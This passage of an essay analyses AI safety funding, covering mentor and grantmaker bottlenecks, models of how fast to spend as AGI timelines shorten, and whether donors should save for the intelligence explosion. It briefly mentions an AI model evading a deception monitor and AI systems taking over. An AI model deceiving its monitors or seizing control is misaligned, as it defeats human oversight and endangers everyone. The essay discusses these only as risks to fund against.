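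Larger funders have had a similar experience. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was still Open Philanthropy, was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. Coefficient Giving now sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and still expects to turn down good proposals. It is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year. In the spring, it had expected to commit about that much to AI safety and biosecurity combined, so the $1.5 billion estimate for the whole field may be slightly low.

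These totals are commitments, some covering two or three years of work, so yearly spending has grown less than they suggest. A funder trying to expand also has some reason to be optimistic about what it can fund. But if the supply of good projects were fixed, funders should have had more trouble finding new ones by now.

In some places, funders have barely begun to support safety work. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety organisations in China have almost no money, although the country has hundreds of billionaires and many able graduates who want to do the work. Chinese law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The first million dollars might do an unusual amount of good there, but a foreign funder may have no way to spend it.

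### Mentors and grantmakers

A new researcher usually needs someone experienced to suggest research problems and notice mistakes. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time and has about 100 mentors. At that ratio, ten times as many fellows would need about 1,000 mentors, but the whole field had about 600 technical researchers in 2025.

The fellowship received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made offers to 5.7% of applicants. After the second stage, it turned away 1,187 people to leave a pool small enough for mentors to review, so some of them may well have been good enough. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804, and 63 of those 189 were put on the waiting list.

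A lack of money probably didn't keep those 63 people out. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For the whole waiting list, that would have cost about $1.7 million, plus housing, travel and staff, which is little for a field that raises more than a billion dollars a year. More funding also wouldn't enable a mentor who already has enough fellows to supervise another one well.

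Funders also need people who can judge proposals. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He writes that if the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually sit in an account for another year. Giving away $150 billion a year, a hundred times the field's present funding, would take 5,000 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 1,500 at $100 million each. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, has the equivalent of about 70 full-time staff on AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

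In a comment on the post, Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of grantmakers could explain the unspent money. He could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, to investigate organisations for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

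Muehlhauser said a good organisation might still have a funding gap because it wants money from other donors, is waiting for Coefficient Giving to review it, or could use more money productively but with a lower return than Coefficient Giving requires. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time identifying missing projects and persuading people to found them, which takes far longer than assessing an application.

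Another grantmaker would help an organisation that is waiting for a review, but not one whose next $10 million would produce less than the required return because of diminishing returns. Alexander's list therefore shows that the field can absorb more money, but not that the money would do as much good as past grants.

Funders can ease this bottleneck. Coefficient Giving has cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it approved an initial $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million this year, and larger grants need less staff time per dollar. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a public platform where newcomers could review projects, build a track record and perhaps move into funded roles. Still, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the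 new money might take years to spend.

### Time to train people and expand organisations

The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* puts the recent acceptance rate at roughly 80%. A fellow who takes the longest extension trains for about 15 months, usually after years of study.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It estimates that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations. In an alumni survey, at least 90% of respondents from the four latest cohorts reported working at a safety organisation, but MATS cautions that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Some alumni would also have entered the field without the fellowship. Even so, these figures suggest that the field has room for more researchers.

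Organisations also take time to grow. Kairos, which runs programmes to bring people into AI safety, doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. At that rate, growing a hundredfold would take a little over three years. The field as a whole would find that rate harder to sustain, because organisations often grow by hiring from one another. The field's staff grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate growing a hundredfold would take nearly 14 years.

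Some spending works faster. An existing team can buy more computing power and run more experiments without training anyone, and AI labour may also help teams get around hiring limits. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Higher salaries may attract people from AI companies, but some of the money will go to people who would have done the same work for less.

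### Problems that must be solved in order

Extra researchers can't help with a step that depends on a result nobody has yet. Suppose a problem would take one team ten years, with two years spent on experiments that must be done one after another and eight on work that any number of teams can divide. With 100 teams, the problem would take 2 + 8/100 = 2.08 years. Adding 900 more teams would save less than a month.

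It is hard to tell how much of alignment research is like this. Cook and Corlouer allow past research to affect the cost of new research:

new research per year = (spending per year)^η × R^α

Here R is the field's existing stock of research, which can lose value over time in the full formula. If α is −0.5, doubling the stock cuts the output of a given budget by 29%. This could happen if progress came to depend on a few hard problems that only a few people could solve, or if newcomers had to learn more and more before they could contribute. If α is 0.5, doubling the stock raises output by 41%, perhaps because earlier researchers have broken a large problem into pieces that others can work on separately.

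Cook set α, which measures how past research affects the difficulty of new research, at zero, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to 1. He was therefore unsure whether past research makes new research easier or harder. If it makes new research easier, some early work could be worth far more than its direct results, because it would let a later, larger field spend its money well.

### Spending more and spending faster

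Returns to safety spending can diminish with the total amount spent or with the speed of spending. If the field does the most useful work first, its tenth billion dollars buys less than its first, even if the spending takes decades. Spending a billion dollars in one year also buys less than spreading it over five if mentors are scarce.

Cook's exponent applies to spending per year, so it shows how spending faster reduces the research a fixed budget buys. If $1 billion a year buys one unit of research a year, a funder with $10 billion can buy ten units over ten years. Spending the same money over two years, at $5 billion a year, buys 5^0.3, or about 1.6, units each year, for a total of 3.2. That is about two-thirds less research. With an exponent of 0.6, the loss is about half.

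This loss grows as timelines shorten, because the field must spend a fixed sum faster for it to be useful before AGI arrives. Diminishing returns to the total amount spent don't worsen in this way. If they were the only kind of diminishing returns, the $10 billion would buy as much research in two years as in ten. They may even matter less when AGI is near, because a field with little time will probably not reach the weaker projects on its list.

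Shortages of mentors, grantmakers and trained staff mostly limit how fast the field can spend money well, as does the need to run some experiments in sequence. Given enough years, today's students can become mentors. A shortage of good ideas would limit the total amount the field could spend well, but Mowshowitz's three rounds suggest that the supply of ideas has been growing.

Cook guesses that the exponent for research would be much lower, at 0.05, in a last-minute rush after funders learned that AGI was only months away. At that exponent, a hundredfold increase in spending adds only about a quarter to output. Panic could waste effort, the most useful work might have to happen inside secure company facilities, and people might care less about money.

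The exponent can also rise. Cook and Corlouer hold it constant, but they acknowledge that funders can make returns fall less steeply by starting new projects and building up their own capacity. A funder who finds that extra money buys little this year may therefore have good reason to spend more on training mentors and grantmakers, if AGI is far enough away for the training to help.

### When returns rise before they fall

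Funders want research mainly because it raises the chance that AGI goes well, and four times as much research need not mean four times the benefit. Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It depends on preparedness, S, which combines research and influence. A simple version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 5)))

The table shows how much one more unit of preparedness adds to this chance. The last column covers the case where nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the curve is equally likely to be steepest at 2, 5 or 8.

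| Starting preparedness | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit | Average gain if difficulty is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

On the simple curve, a unit of preparedness is worth about eight times as much in the middle as near either end. This shape could be realistic if half-finished safety work does little good. For example, a monitoring system that catches nine kinds of deception may be nearly useless against a model that can find the tenth. But if many partial measures each remove a little risk, the curve may have no flat stretch at the start.

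Uncertainty about the difficulty removes most of the effect. The gains in the last column are almost equal, so a funder who doesn't know where the steep part is has little reason to expect the next unit to be worth much more than the last. The gains also depend on effort being able to change the outcome, so every gain in the table halves if there is a 50% chance that AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does.

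The S-curve applies to preparedness (S), and each extra dollar adds less of it as spending grows. Suppose S is now 1 and current spending will raise it to 2 before AGI arrives. If extra spending raises S according to the returns exponent, the chances of success are as follows.

| Spending | Chance of success at η = 0.3 | Chance of success at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 12% | 50% |
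| 100 times | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | almost 100% |

At an exponent of 0.3, the hundredfold increase in spending buys only four times as much research but makes success ten times as likely. This is the best reply to anyone who dismisses Colbourn's numbers because of diminishing returns. Yet each extra dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before, because the cost of additional research rises faster than its effect on that chance. At an exponent of 0.6, each extra dollar adds more than the one before until spending reaches about eight or nine times its present level, after which each adds less.

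These percentages depend on an invented starting point. In Cook and Corlouer's full model, which uses their own guesses, multiplying the starting capital by ten roughly doubles the measure of success.

### How much more is worth spending

A funder should add money to AI safety until the next dollar would do as much good somewhere else. If we leave the S-curve aside and value each unit of research equally, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to spending^(η − 1). With η = 0.3, it falls to a fifth of its present level if spending rises tenfold, and to a twenty-fifth if spending rises a hundredfold.

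The table below shows how much more good the next dollar must do in AI safety today than in its best other use for each full increase in spending to be worthwhile.

| Increase in spending | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8 times as much | 5 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 100 times | 63 times as much | 25 times as much | 6 times as much |
| 1,000 times | 501 times as much | 126 times as much | 16 times as much |

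A donor choosing between AI safety and an ordinary charity might believe that safety does 25 times as much good, especially if she gives great weight to future generations. She would find that harder to believe if the alternative were preventing engineered pandemics, and should then probably want a much smaller increase than Colbourn's.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that the field already has enough money. That claim is true only if the next dollar does no more good in AI safety than elsewhere, and steeply falling returns don't show this. At an exponent of 0.3, if the next dollar did just twice as much good in AI safety as elsewhere, the funder should raise spending to about 2.7 times its current level.

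## Models of how fast to spend as timelines shorten

A funder of AI safety has to choose a spending rate, the share of her capital she spends each year. Research she pays for now will be ready if AGI comes early. Money she invests instead can buy more research later, but only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. In the main models of this choice, shorter timelines usually call for faster spending, but the recommended rate ranges from zero to about 35% a year across models.

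### Michael Dickens's models

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a model to check the intuition that a nearer AGI date means spending faster. He did not trust the intuition alone because people are bad at reasoning about exponential growth. The model treats all AI safety donors as one funder with a fixed sum of money. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI is safe if the funder has paid for enough research by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies.

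The funder knows neither the date of AGI nor the amount of research needed. Dickens gives each a log-normal distribution, in which a value twice the median is as likely as one half the median. If AGI turns out safe, the funder spends whatever money is left, and Dickens values this at the logarithm of the sum. The funder therefore tries to maximise the total, over all future decades, of

chance AGI arrives in that decade × chance the research is enough × ln(capital left)

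Spending raises the middle term and lowers the last one.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| 2050 | Rises to a peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. William Kiely, a commenter, objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with whether humanity survives, so the funder should maximise the chance of safe AGI. An earlier version of the model did that and gave much higher spending rates. Under some conditions, the funder spent everything it had left during or shortly before the most dangerous decade. Dickens changed the model because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety. He wanted to see whether shorter timelines still led to faster spending when money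 had other uses, and they did. But for a fund that exists only to make AGI safe, Kiely's version is closer to the real problem, and the 5% ceiling doesn't apply.

The logarithm also makes the value of survival depend on the unit in which the funder measures money, because extinction counts as zero. The choice of unit shouldn't affect a sensible spending rate. For a funder with $10 billion, losing half of it is as bad as a 3% proportional fall in the chance of survival if the unit is a dollar, and as bad as a 7.5% fall if the unit is a million dollars.

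Another commenter asked about researchers' time instead of money. Dickens applied the same model to a field that had 1% of the research capacity it needed and could expand that capacity by 20% a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This plan is appealing because capacity would grow almost 200-fold by then, but it means doing no safety research in the half of cases where AGI arrives before 2050. Dickens was unsure whether he had modelled labour correctly.

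Five years later, Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, used a simpler method to plan his own giving. He assumed that his money would stop mattering after the "singularity", roughly the point at which AI transforms the world, and that he would give equal amounts each year if he knew when it was coming. If it were equally likely to come in five years or in ten, he would give away half his fund over five years and the other half over ten. That comes to 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. More generally, the share to give in year T is the sum, over every year t from T onwards, of

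chance the singularity comes in year t ÷ t

A donor whose median estimate for AGI is seven years away should give about 20% of his money in the first year, while a donor certain that it will arrive in seven years would give 14%. Uncertainty speeds up giving because the chance of an earlier date raises this year's donation by more than the chance of a later date lowers it.

Shorter timelines explain only a small part of the jump from 5% to 20%. With a ten-year median and the same proportional uncertainty, the newer method would still put first-year spending at about 14%. Most of the difference comes from Dickens's assumptions, since the newer method treats leftover money as worthless and ignores investment returns.

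### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

The model that Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022 has around 40 inputs. It again has a single funder, who now divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers and policy. The funder's capital, M, grows with investment and shrinks with spending:

change in M per year = rM − research spending − influence spending

Cook set the growth rate, r, at 20% a year in 2022, falling towards 8.5%. The starting figure was so high because it included money from new donors.

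Research (R) and influence (I) build up with spending and lose value over time. With Cook's guesses for the inputs, including the returns exponents of 0.3 and 0.2, the equations are

change in R per year = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03R

change in I per year = (influence spending)^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25I

At these rates, research loses half its value in about 23 years, for example because developers stop building the kind of AI it concerns. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, since the company that listens to the field today may not be the one that builds AGI. The term I^0.3 reflects the assumption that influence is easier to gain for people who already have some, because others trust them. The competition factor, c, is the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. Cook put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02, at which point influence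 would cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

A field with one unit each of research and influence has a preparedness of 1. If it lost all its influence, its preparedness would fall to 0.18, or only to 0.6 if research could fully replace influence. Cook thought of AI risk as mainly a technical problem, but one that researchers could not solve in practice without influencing AI companies.

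The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t follows the S-shaped curve, whose full form is

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. (The appendix on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the "1 /". That must be a misprint, because the chance of success would then always be greater than 1.)

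The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the last step averages over the possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The model represents the timeline with p(t), the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The final factor accounts for other catastrophes that could make the work useless before AGI arrives, and it makes success in 2100 count for 21% as much as success in 2022. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes U, so moving a dollar to another year, or between research and influence, would not raise U. Cook and Corlouer search for this schedule by computer, but warn that the search doesn't always find the best one.

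### How much the model says to spend

The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the proportional gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

| Chance of success if AGI came immediately | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
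| 10% (medium) | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (gain 12%) | 6–8% (gain 6%) | 5–9% (gain 2%) |

The gains for the hard cases are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. The gains are proportional, so a 39% gain would turn a 20% chance of success into about 28%. The best schedule generally does 5 to 15% better than spending only what the investments earn.

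In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending when AGI is near and slower spending when it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A field facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness barely helps. If AGI is likely by 2030, the field has no time to grow its money, so it has to spend heavily to have any chance of reaching the steep part. If AGI is likely around 2050, it can invest first and reach the steep part later with several times as much money. On an easier problem, early spending already does some good, so the field has less reason to rush or to wait.

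In the model, a funder occasionally does best by betting against its own timeline. A funder who expects AGI around 2030 may do best to save if spending now can hardly help but a few decades of preparation could. A funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 may do best to spend quickly if influence is essential and about to become much more expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought the second bet deserved more study because funders would soon lose the chance to make it.

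All nine results assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is and how quickly returns fall. In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that treated nearly every input as uncertain. The best constant spending rate in that simulation was only 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures are rough because Cook used few samples, but for someone who shares his uncertainty, they are a better guide than the 35% in the corner of the table. They support a moderate increase over 2022 spending, without a sudden rush.

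Cook and Corlouer's second model replaces money with capacity, which includes skills, people and trust. The field can "crunch" by using up capacity on work that helps immediately but loses half its value in about 17 months, such as applying safety methods to current systems. The best plan uses 5 to 10% of capacity this way each year if the median AGI date is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. These rates are much lower than those for money, mainly because Cook assumed that capacity was growing by 40% a year. Short timelines might therefore be a stronger reason to spend money quickly than to pull students out of training.

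In every version of the capacity model, crunching peaks after the most likely year for AGI. One commenter found this so strange that he wondered whether it refuted the model. A late peak can make sense if capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. The field would then be much stronger a few years after the most likely date, and would probably still be in time. But this reasoning depends heavily on fast growth continuing.

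### What a funder gains by correcting her timeline

Cook later used the model to estimate the value of knowing when AGI will arrive. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. The table shows what happens when a funder who is certain of one timeline becomes certain of the other and changes her spending to match. Success is the value of U for problems of medium difficulty.

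| Change of view | Success on the old schedule | Success on the new schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium to short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Short to medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary rounds the larger gain to 40% and attributes it to the funder who switches from medium to short timelines. In his detailed results, shown in the table, the larger gain comes from switching from short to medium timelines, and he writes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most. This makes sense in the model, because money spent too early earns no returns. It also matters for Colbourn's rule, since a funder who treats the 10% date as a firm deadline spends as though she were sure of a short timeline, and by her own forecast she is probably wrong.

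Small changes in confidence matter far less. Cook found that adjusting the spending schedule gained a funder little or nothing when their confidence in the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it moved from 40% to 60%.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a funder divides her money between this decade and the next, and whatever she saves doubles in value. Research output is spending to the power 0.3. Research from this decade is useful whenever AGI comes, but research from the next is useful only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If p is the chance of AGI this decade and x is the share she spends now, she should choose x to maximise

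x^0.3 + (1 − p) × (2(1 − x))^0.3

| Chance of AGI this decade | Best share to spend this decade |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 9% | 46.0% |
| 11% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 88% |

Crossing Colbourn's 10% line raises the best share by less than one percentage point. A funder who kept to her old plan would lose less than 0.01% of her expected research, because the amount changes very little near the best plan. The difference between 10% and 80% is large enough to change what she does. In this calculation, she therefore gains a lot from finding out whether the chance is closer to 10% or 80%, and almost nothing from finding out whether it has passed 10%.

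Cook noticed a possible exception. He thought that in parts of his main model, a small rise in confidence in short timelines could shift spending strongly towards the present. An S-shaped curve can produce such a jump because two very different plans may be almost equally good. But the jump would come at a different probability for each set of inputs, so this is not a reason to treat 10% as special.

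### Several funders playing a game

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford University, commented that Cook and Corlouer's approach was broadly right for someone who controlled the entire AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes it a game theory problem.

Suppose two funders, Ana and Ben, have $1 billion each to spend over two decades, and ignore investment returns. Ana expects AGI soon and wants the field to spend $1.2 billion this decade and $0.8 billion in the next. Ben expects AGI later and wants the reverse. If they each divided their own money in these proportions, Ana would spend $0.6 billion this decade and Ben $0.4 billion. But that total of $1 billion is more than Ben wants, so he cuts his share to $0.2 billion. The total is now too low for Ana, so she spends her entire $1 billion this decade. Ben responds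 by spending nothing until the next decade.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, proves a similar result for funders who differ in patience and support the same public good. In the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing early and the impatient one spends nothing late. The impatient funder also benefits from moving first, because she can spend more now, knowing that the patient funder will pay for later years. The funders divide the years this completely in only one equilibrium, and the game has others, including efficient ones.

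The paper is about patience and doesn't discuss AGI dates, but expecting AGI soon has much the same effect as impatience, since both lead a funder to give less weight to later spending. Her best spending rate depends on how fast everyone else spends. If the field spends 3% of its capital a year and a small donor thinks it should spend 12%, she should give away her whole fund now, rather than 12% of it. If she thinks the field is spending too fast, she should save everything. Trammell finds that when impatient funders control nearly all the money, forcing a small patient funder to spend early would hurt her almost as much as confiscating her fund.

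Future donors matter for the same reason. A commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* bases their giving partly on how much others will donate later, and expects that amount to grow as people become richer and more aware of AI. This is a good argument for giving now, even for someone whose median date for AGI is fairly late.

Cook replied that treating the field as one actor was probably close enough, because its funders share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe. He was also fairly sure that AI companies were not changing their safety effort in response to the field's work. His defence still has some force, since Coefficient Giving provides most of the field's philanthropic money. But funders who share a goal can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and Ana and Ben would play the same game even if they were equally worried about AI takeover. The defence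 will also weaken if many employees of AI companies become large donors with their own timelines.

### Errors and omissions

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the model's numbers unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional part of the model in which the funder learns that AGI is imminent and spends some of the remaining money in a rush. Cook lowers the returns exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 for the rush, which should make research spending less effective, but the effect depends on the unit of money. If the unit is $1 million, $100 million is 100 units, and the lower exponent cuts output from 4.0 to 1.3. If the unit is $1 billion, the same sum is 0.1 units, and output rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

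Cook accepted the criticism but pointed out that his main results included no fire alarm and measured money in millions. He planned to keep a single exponent and multiply the output of last-minute spending by a constant instead. He later called the original method "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results. The estimates that depend on a fire alarm therefore deserve little weight, including one that a year's warning would raise U by 56%. The nine main results don't contain this error, though Trammell thought someone should check the whole model closely before relying on it.

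Even a model without errors would be missing several things that matter:

- Returns stay fixed over time, however suddenly the field expands. One commenter suspected that a sudden increase would do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for extravagance.
- All safety research comes from the funder's own spending. Cook and Corlouer considered this the model's greatest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and companies do most of the work, the funder's schedule makes little difference.
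- Spending cannot delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer doubted that the field could do much to delay an early arrival, so they expected the omission to matter mainly for later dates. It makes the model no use for judging Colbourn's proposed treaty, whose whole purpose is delay.
- The probability of AGI starts at zero and is small for the first few years, because the model uses a log-normal distribution. Cook and Corlouer note that giving those years more weight would raise early spending in the capacity model.

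Ignoring outside research has become a more serious omission since 2022, because Anthropic's safety computing alone may now cost roughly half as much as all philanthropic funding for AI safety. A funder might do more good by paying for work that companies neglect than by finding the best year to spend.

### The inputs since 2022

Cook and Corlouer started from $32.3 billion of capital across effective altruism and assumed that at least $4 billion of it was for AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, held $17 billion of the total, and his fortune vanished when the exchange collapsed in November 2022, within weeks of the paper's publication. If the same share went to AI risk, the remaining $15.3 billion would have included about $1.9 billion for it. In the model, halving the starting capital cuts U by 31%. A funder with less money should usually spend a smaller share of it too, because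 she needs to save for longer to reach the steep part of the success curve.

The field's potential capital has since grown to between $40 billion and $100 billion, or 10 to 25 times the original input. At that size, giving $1.5 billion a year is a spending rate of about 1.5 to 4%, roughly the same as in 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair to today's donors, because much of that capital is in shares they cannot yet sell.

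Timelines have also shortened. When Cook chose his inputs, Metaculus's median date for AGI was 2040, eighteen years away. It is now around 2030, about four years away. The model's 2030 column put AGI eight years away, which today would correspond to a median of about 2034. Applying that column's rates of 25 to 35% to today's potential capital implies that the field should spend $10 billion to $35 billion a year. That is far more than its present mentors and grantmakers could handle, and the model doesn't account for the downsides of such a sudden jump. The estimate is therefore a poor way to set next year's budget, though it does give the field a good reason to expand quickly.

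The most disputed input is now the growth rate of capital. In the discussion of *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, one side assumed that investments would earn 5% a year after inflation, while the other thought funds that bet on AI could earn 50 to 100%. Over seven years, a dollar becomes $1.41 at 5% and $17 at 50%. The argument for the lower figure is that investors can already see how well AI shares have done, and that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is optimistic and gives 10 to 100 times as a plausible range for total returns.

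Higher returns can justify spending either more slowly or faster. They make each saved dollar more valuable, but they also make a funder richer later, so she can spend a larger share now and still have plenty left. In Cook and Corlouer's model, lower growth reduced the best spending rate, though they didn't test growth close to 50% a year. Returns also help only if money can still buy something useful when AGI is close. Cook has since guessed that it most likely won't, and leans towards giving more aggressively.

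## Whether to hold money back until AI can do the research

Cook guesses that money will buy little once AGI is close, but Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that donors should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion". This is the period when AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. If they are right, a large donor who expects AGI soon may have reason to give less now.

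### The argument for waiting

MacAskill and Davidson set out the argument in July 2026, in an informal podcast about unfinished research. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times, and that the market has not priced this in. A commenter on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* gives a rough reason to expect returns in that range. If AI, robotics, chips and their supply chains are about 3% of all capital today and grow to be nearly all of it, an investor in those industries would end up with about 30 times her money. This estimate is too high if the industries grow by selling new shares, because the new shareholders would get part of the gain.

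MacAskill and Davidson, unlike Dickens, don't regard AGI as a deadline for spending, and they expect AI labour to remove the hiring limit. If AI could fully replace human workers, a funder could buy computing time instead of hiring researchers and grantmakers, and use it for work on biodefence, information security, AI interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and neglected subjects such as population ethics. They also expect donors who adapt faster than large institutions to find unusually good bargains.

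In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, Carol N (2026) says that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks the right figure is 30 to 50%. MacAskill would still fund good opportunities now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. He thinks the best current spending often prepares a donor to give more money, faster and more effectively, at the crucial time.

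MacAskill and Davidson also give reasons to doubt their case for waiting. New money may crowd out a patient donor's money, overspending may attract grifters, and giving opportunities may be worse in a richer world. MacAskill worries that the whole argument could fail if donors can learn to give well at scale only through slow, real-world experience. Both consider the case much weaker for small donors, probably because a small donor can give everything away without using up the best opportunities.

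### How much research AI was doing by late 2026

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

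Despite this rapid progress, a funder cannot yet buy a whole research team as computing time, but she can buy a lot of help for an existing team. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Giving the same amount to each of the safety field's 600 or so technical researchers would cost about $360 million a year. At that rate, the $12,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing would last five days. Safety researchers may not be able to use that much AI well, but a funder who thinks AI labour is valuable can already spend a lot on it.

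Rapid automation also leaves less time for investments to grow. A fund growing 50% a year takes almost six years to grow tenfold, and one growing 100% a year takes a little over three. If AI can do most research by 2028, most of a tenfold return would have to come from a surge in AI share prices during the intelligence explosion.

### Whether outsiders will be able to buy AI labour

Cotra said in her interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as it improves. But her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, notes that none has committed a specific share of its AI labour to safety. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies assign too little of that labour to safety, since competition will put them under great pressure to keep improving their models. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able researchers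 might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety.

In Anthropic's sample week, safety received 12% of AI-run research computing, which is 120 times Cotra's figure. She may therefore be too pessimistic, but nothing commits the company to keep the share that high. She would like companies to raise the share gradually, because large corporations find sudden changes difficult.

Philanthropists could pay for safety work that companies neglect. When Cotra gave the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought most of the money might go to computing within a few years, if AI became better than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded. She still rejected the idea of waiting until then to do anything.

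A company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself, or charge outsiders more than they could pay because it could use the same chips to train its next model. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close enough at first that anyone with enough money can buy AI labour, but she is much less sure that this will still be true later.

She suggests that funders protect themselves against a rise in the price of AI labour by holding AI shares, or by owning chips and renting them out until they need them. They would still need a deal with a developer to run the latest models on those chips. Part of the return on AI shares would only offset the higher price. If a funder's shares rise tenfold while AI labour becomes ten times more expensive, the shares will buy no more of it than before.

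A funder that waits also has to recognise when to start spending. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually had to persuade a manager, who then persuaded someone higher up, sometimes through four layers. Cotra said a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour might need a different process. She also agreed with Wiblin that a donor might hesitate for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

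### A break-even calculation

Suppose a dollar buys one unit of research today. If a funder invests it, the amount she can expect to buy later is

G × q ÷ P

Here G is the number of dollars it has grown to, q is the chance that the money is still usable, and P is the price of a unit of research relative to today's price. The money might be unusable, for example, because AI systems have already taken over or because no company will sell its best models.

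If the dollar grows to $10, the price of research stays the same, and the money has a 50% chance of being usable, she can expect to buy five units. Waiting and spending now break even when q = P/G, which here is 10%. The table gives this break-even chance for other returns and prices.

| Growth of the investment | Research costs a tenth as much | Price unchanged | Research costs ten times as much |
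|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 times (5% a year for five years) | 8% | 78% | Waiting never pays |
| 10 times | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 times | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The price matters as much as the return. If AI makes research ten times cheaper, even ordinary investments can justify waiting.

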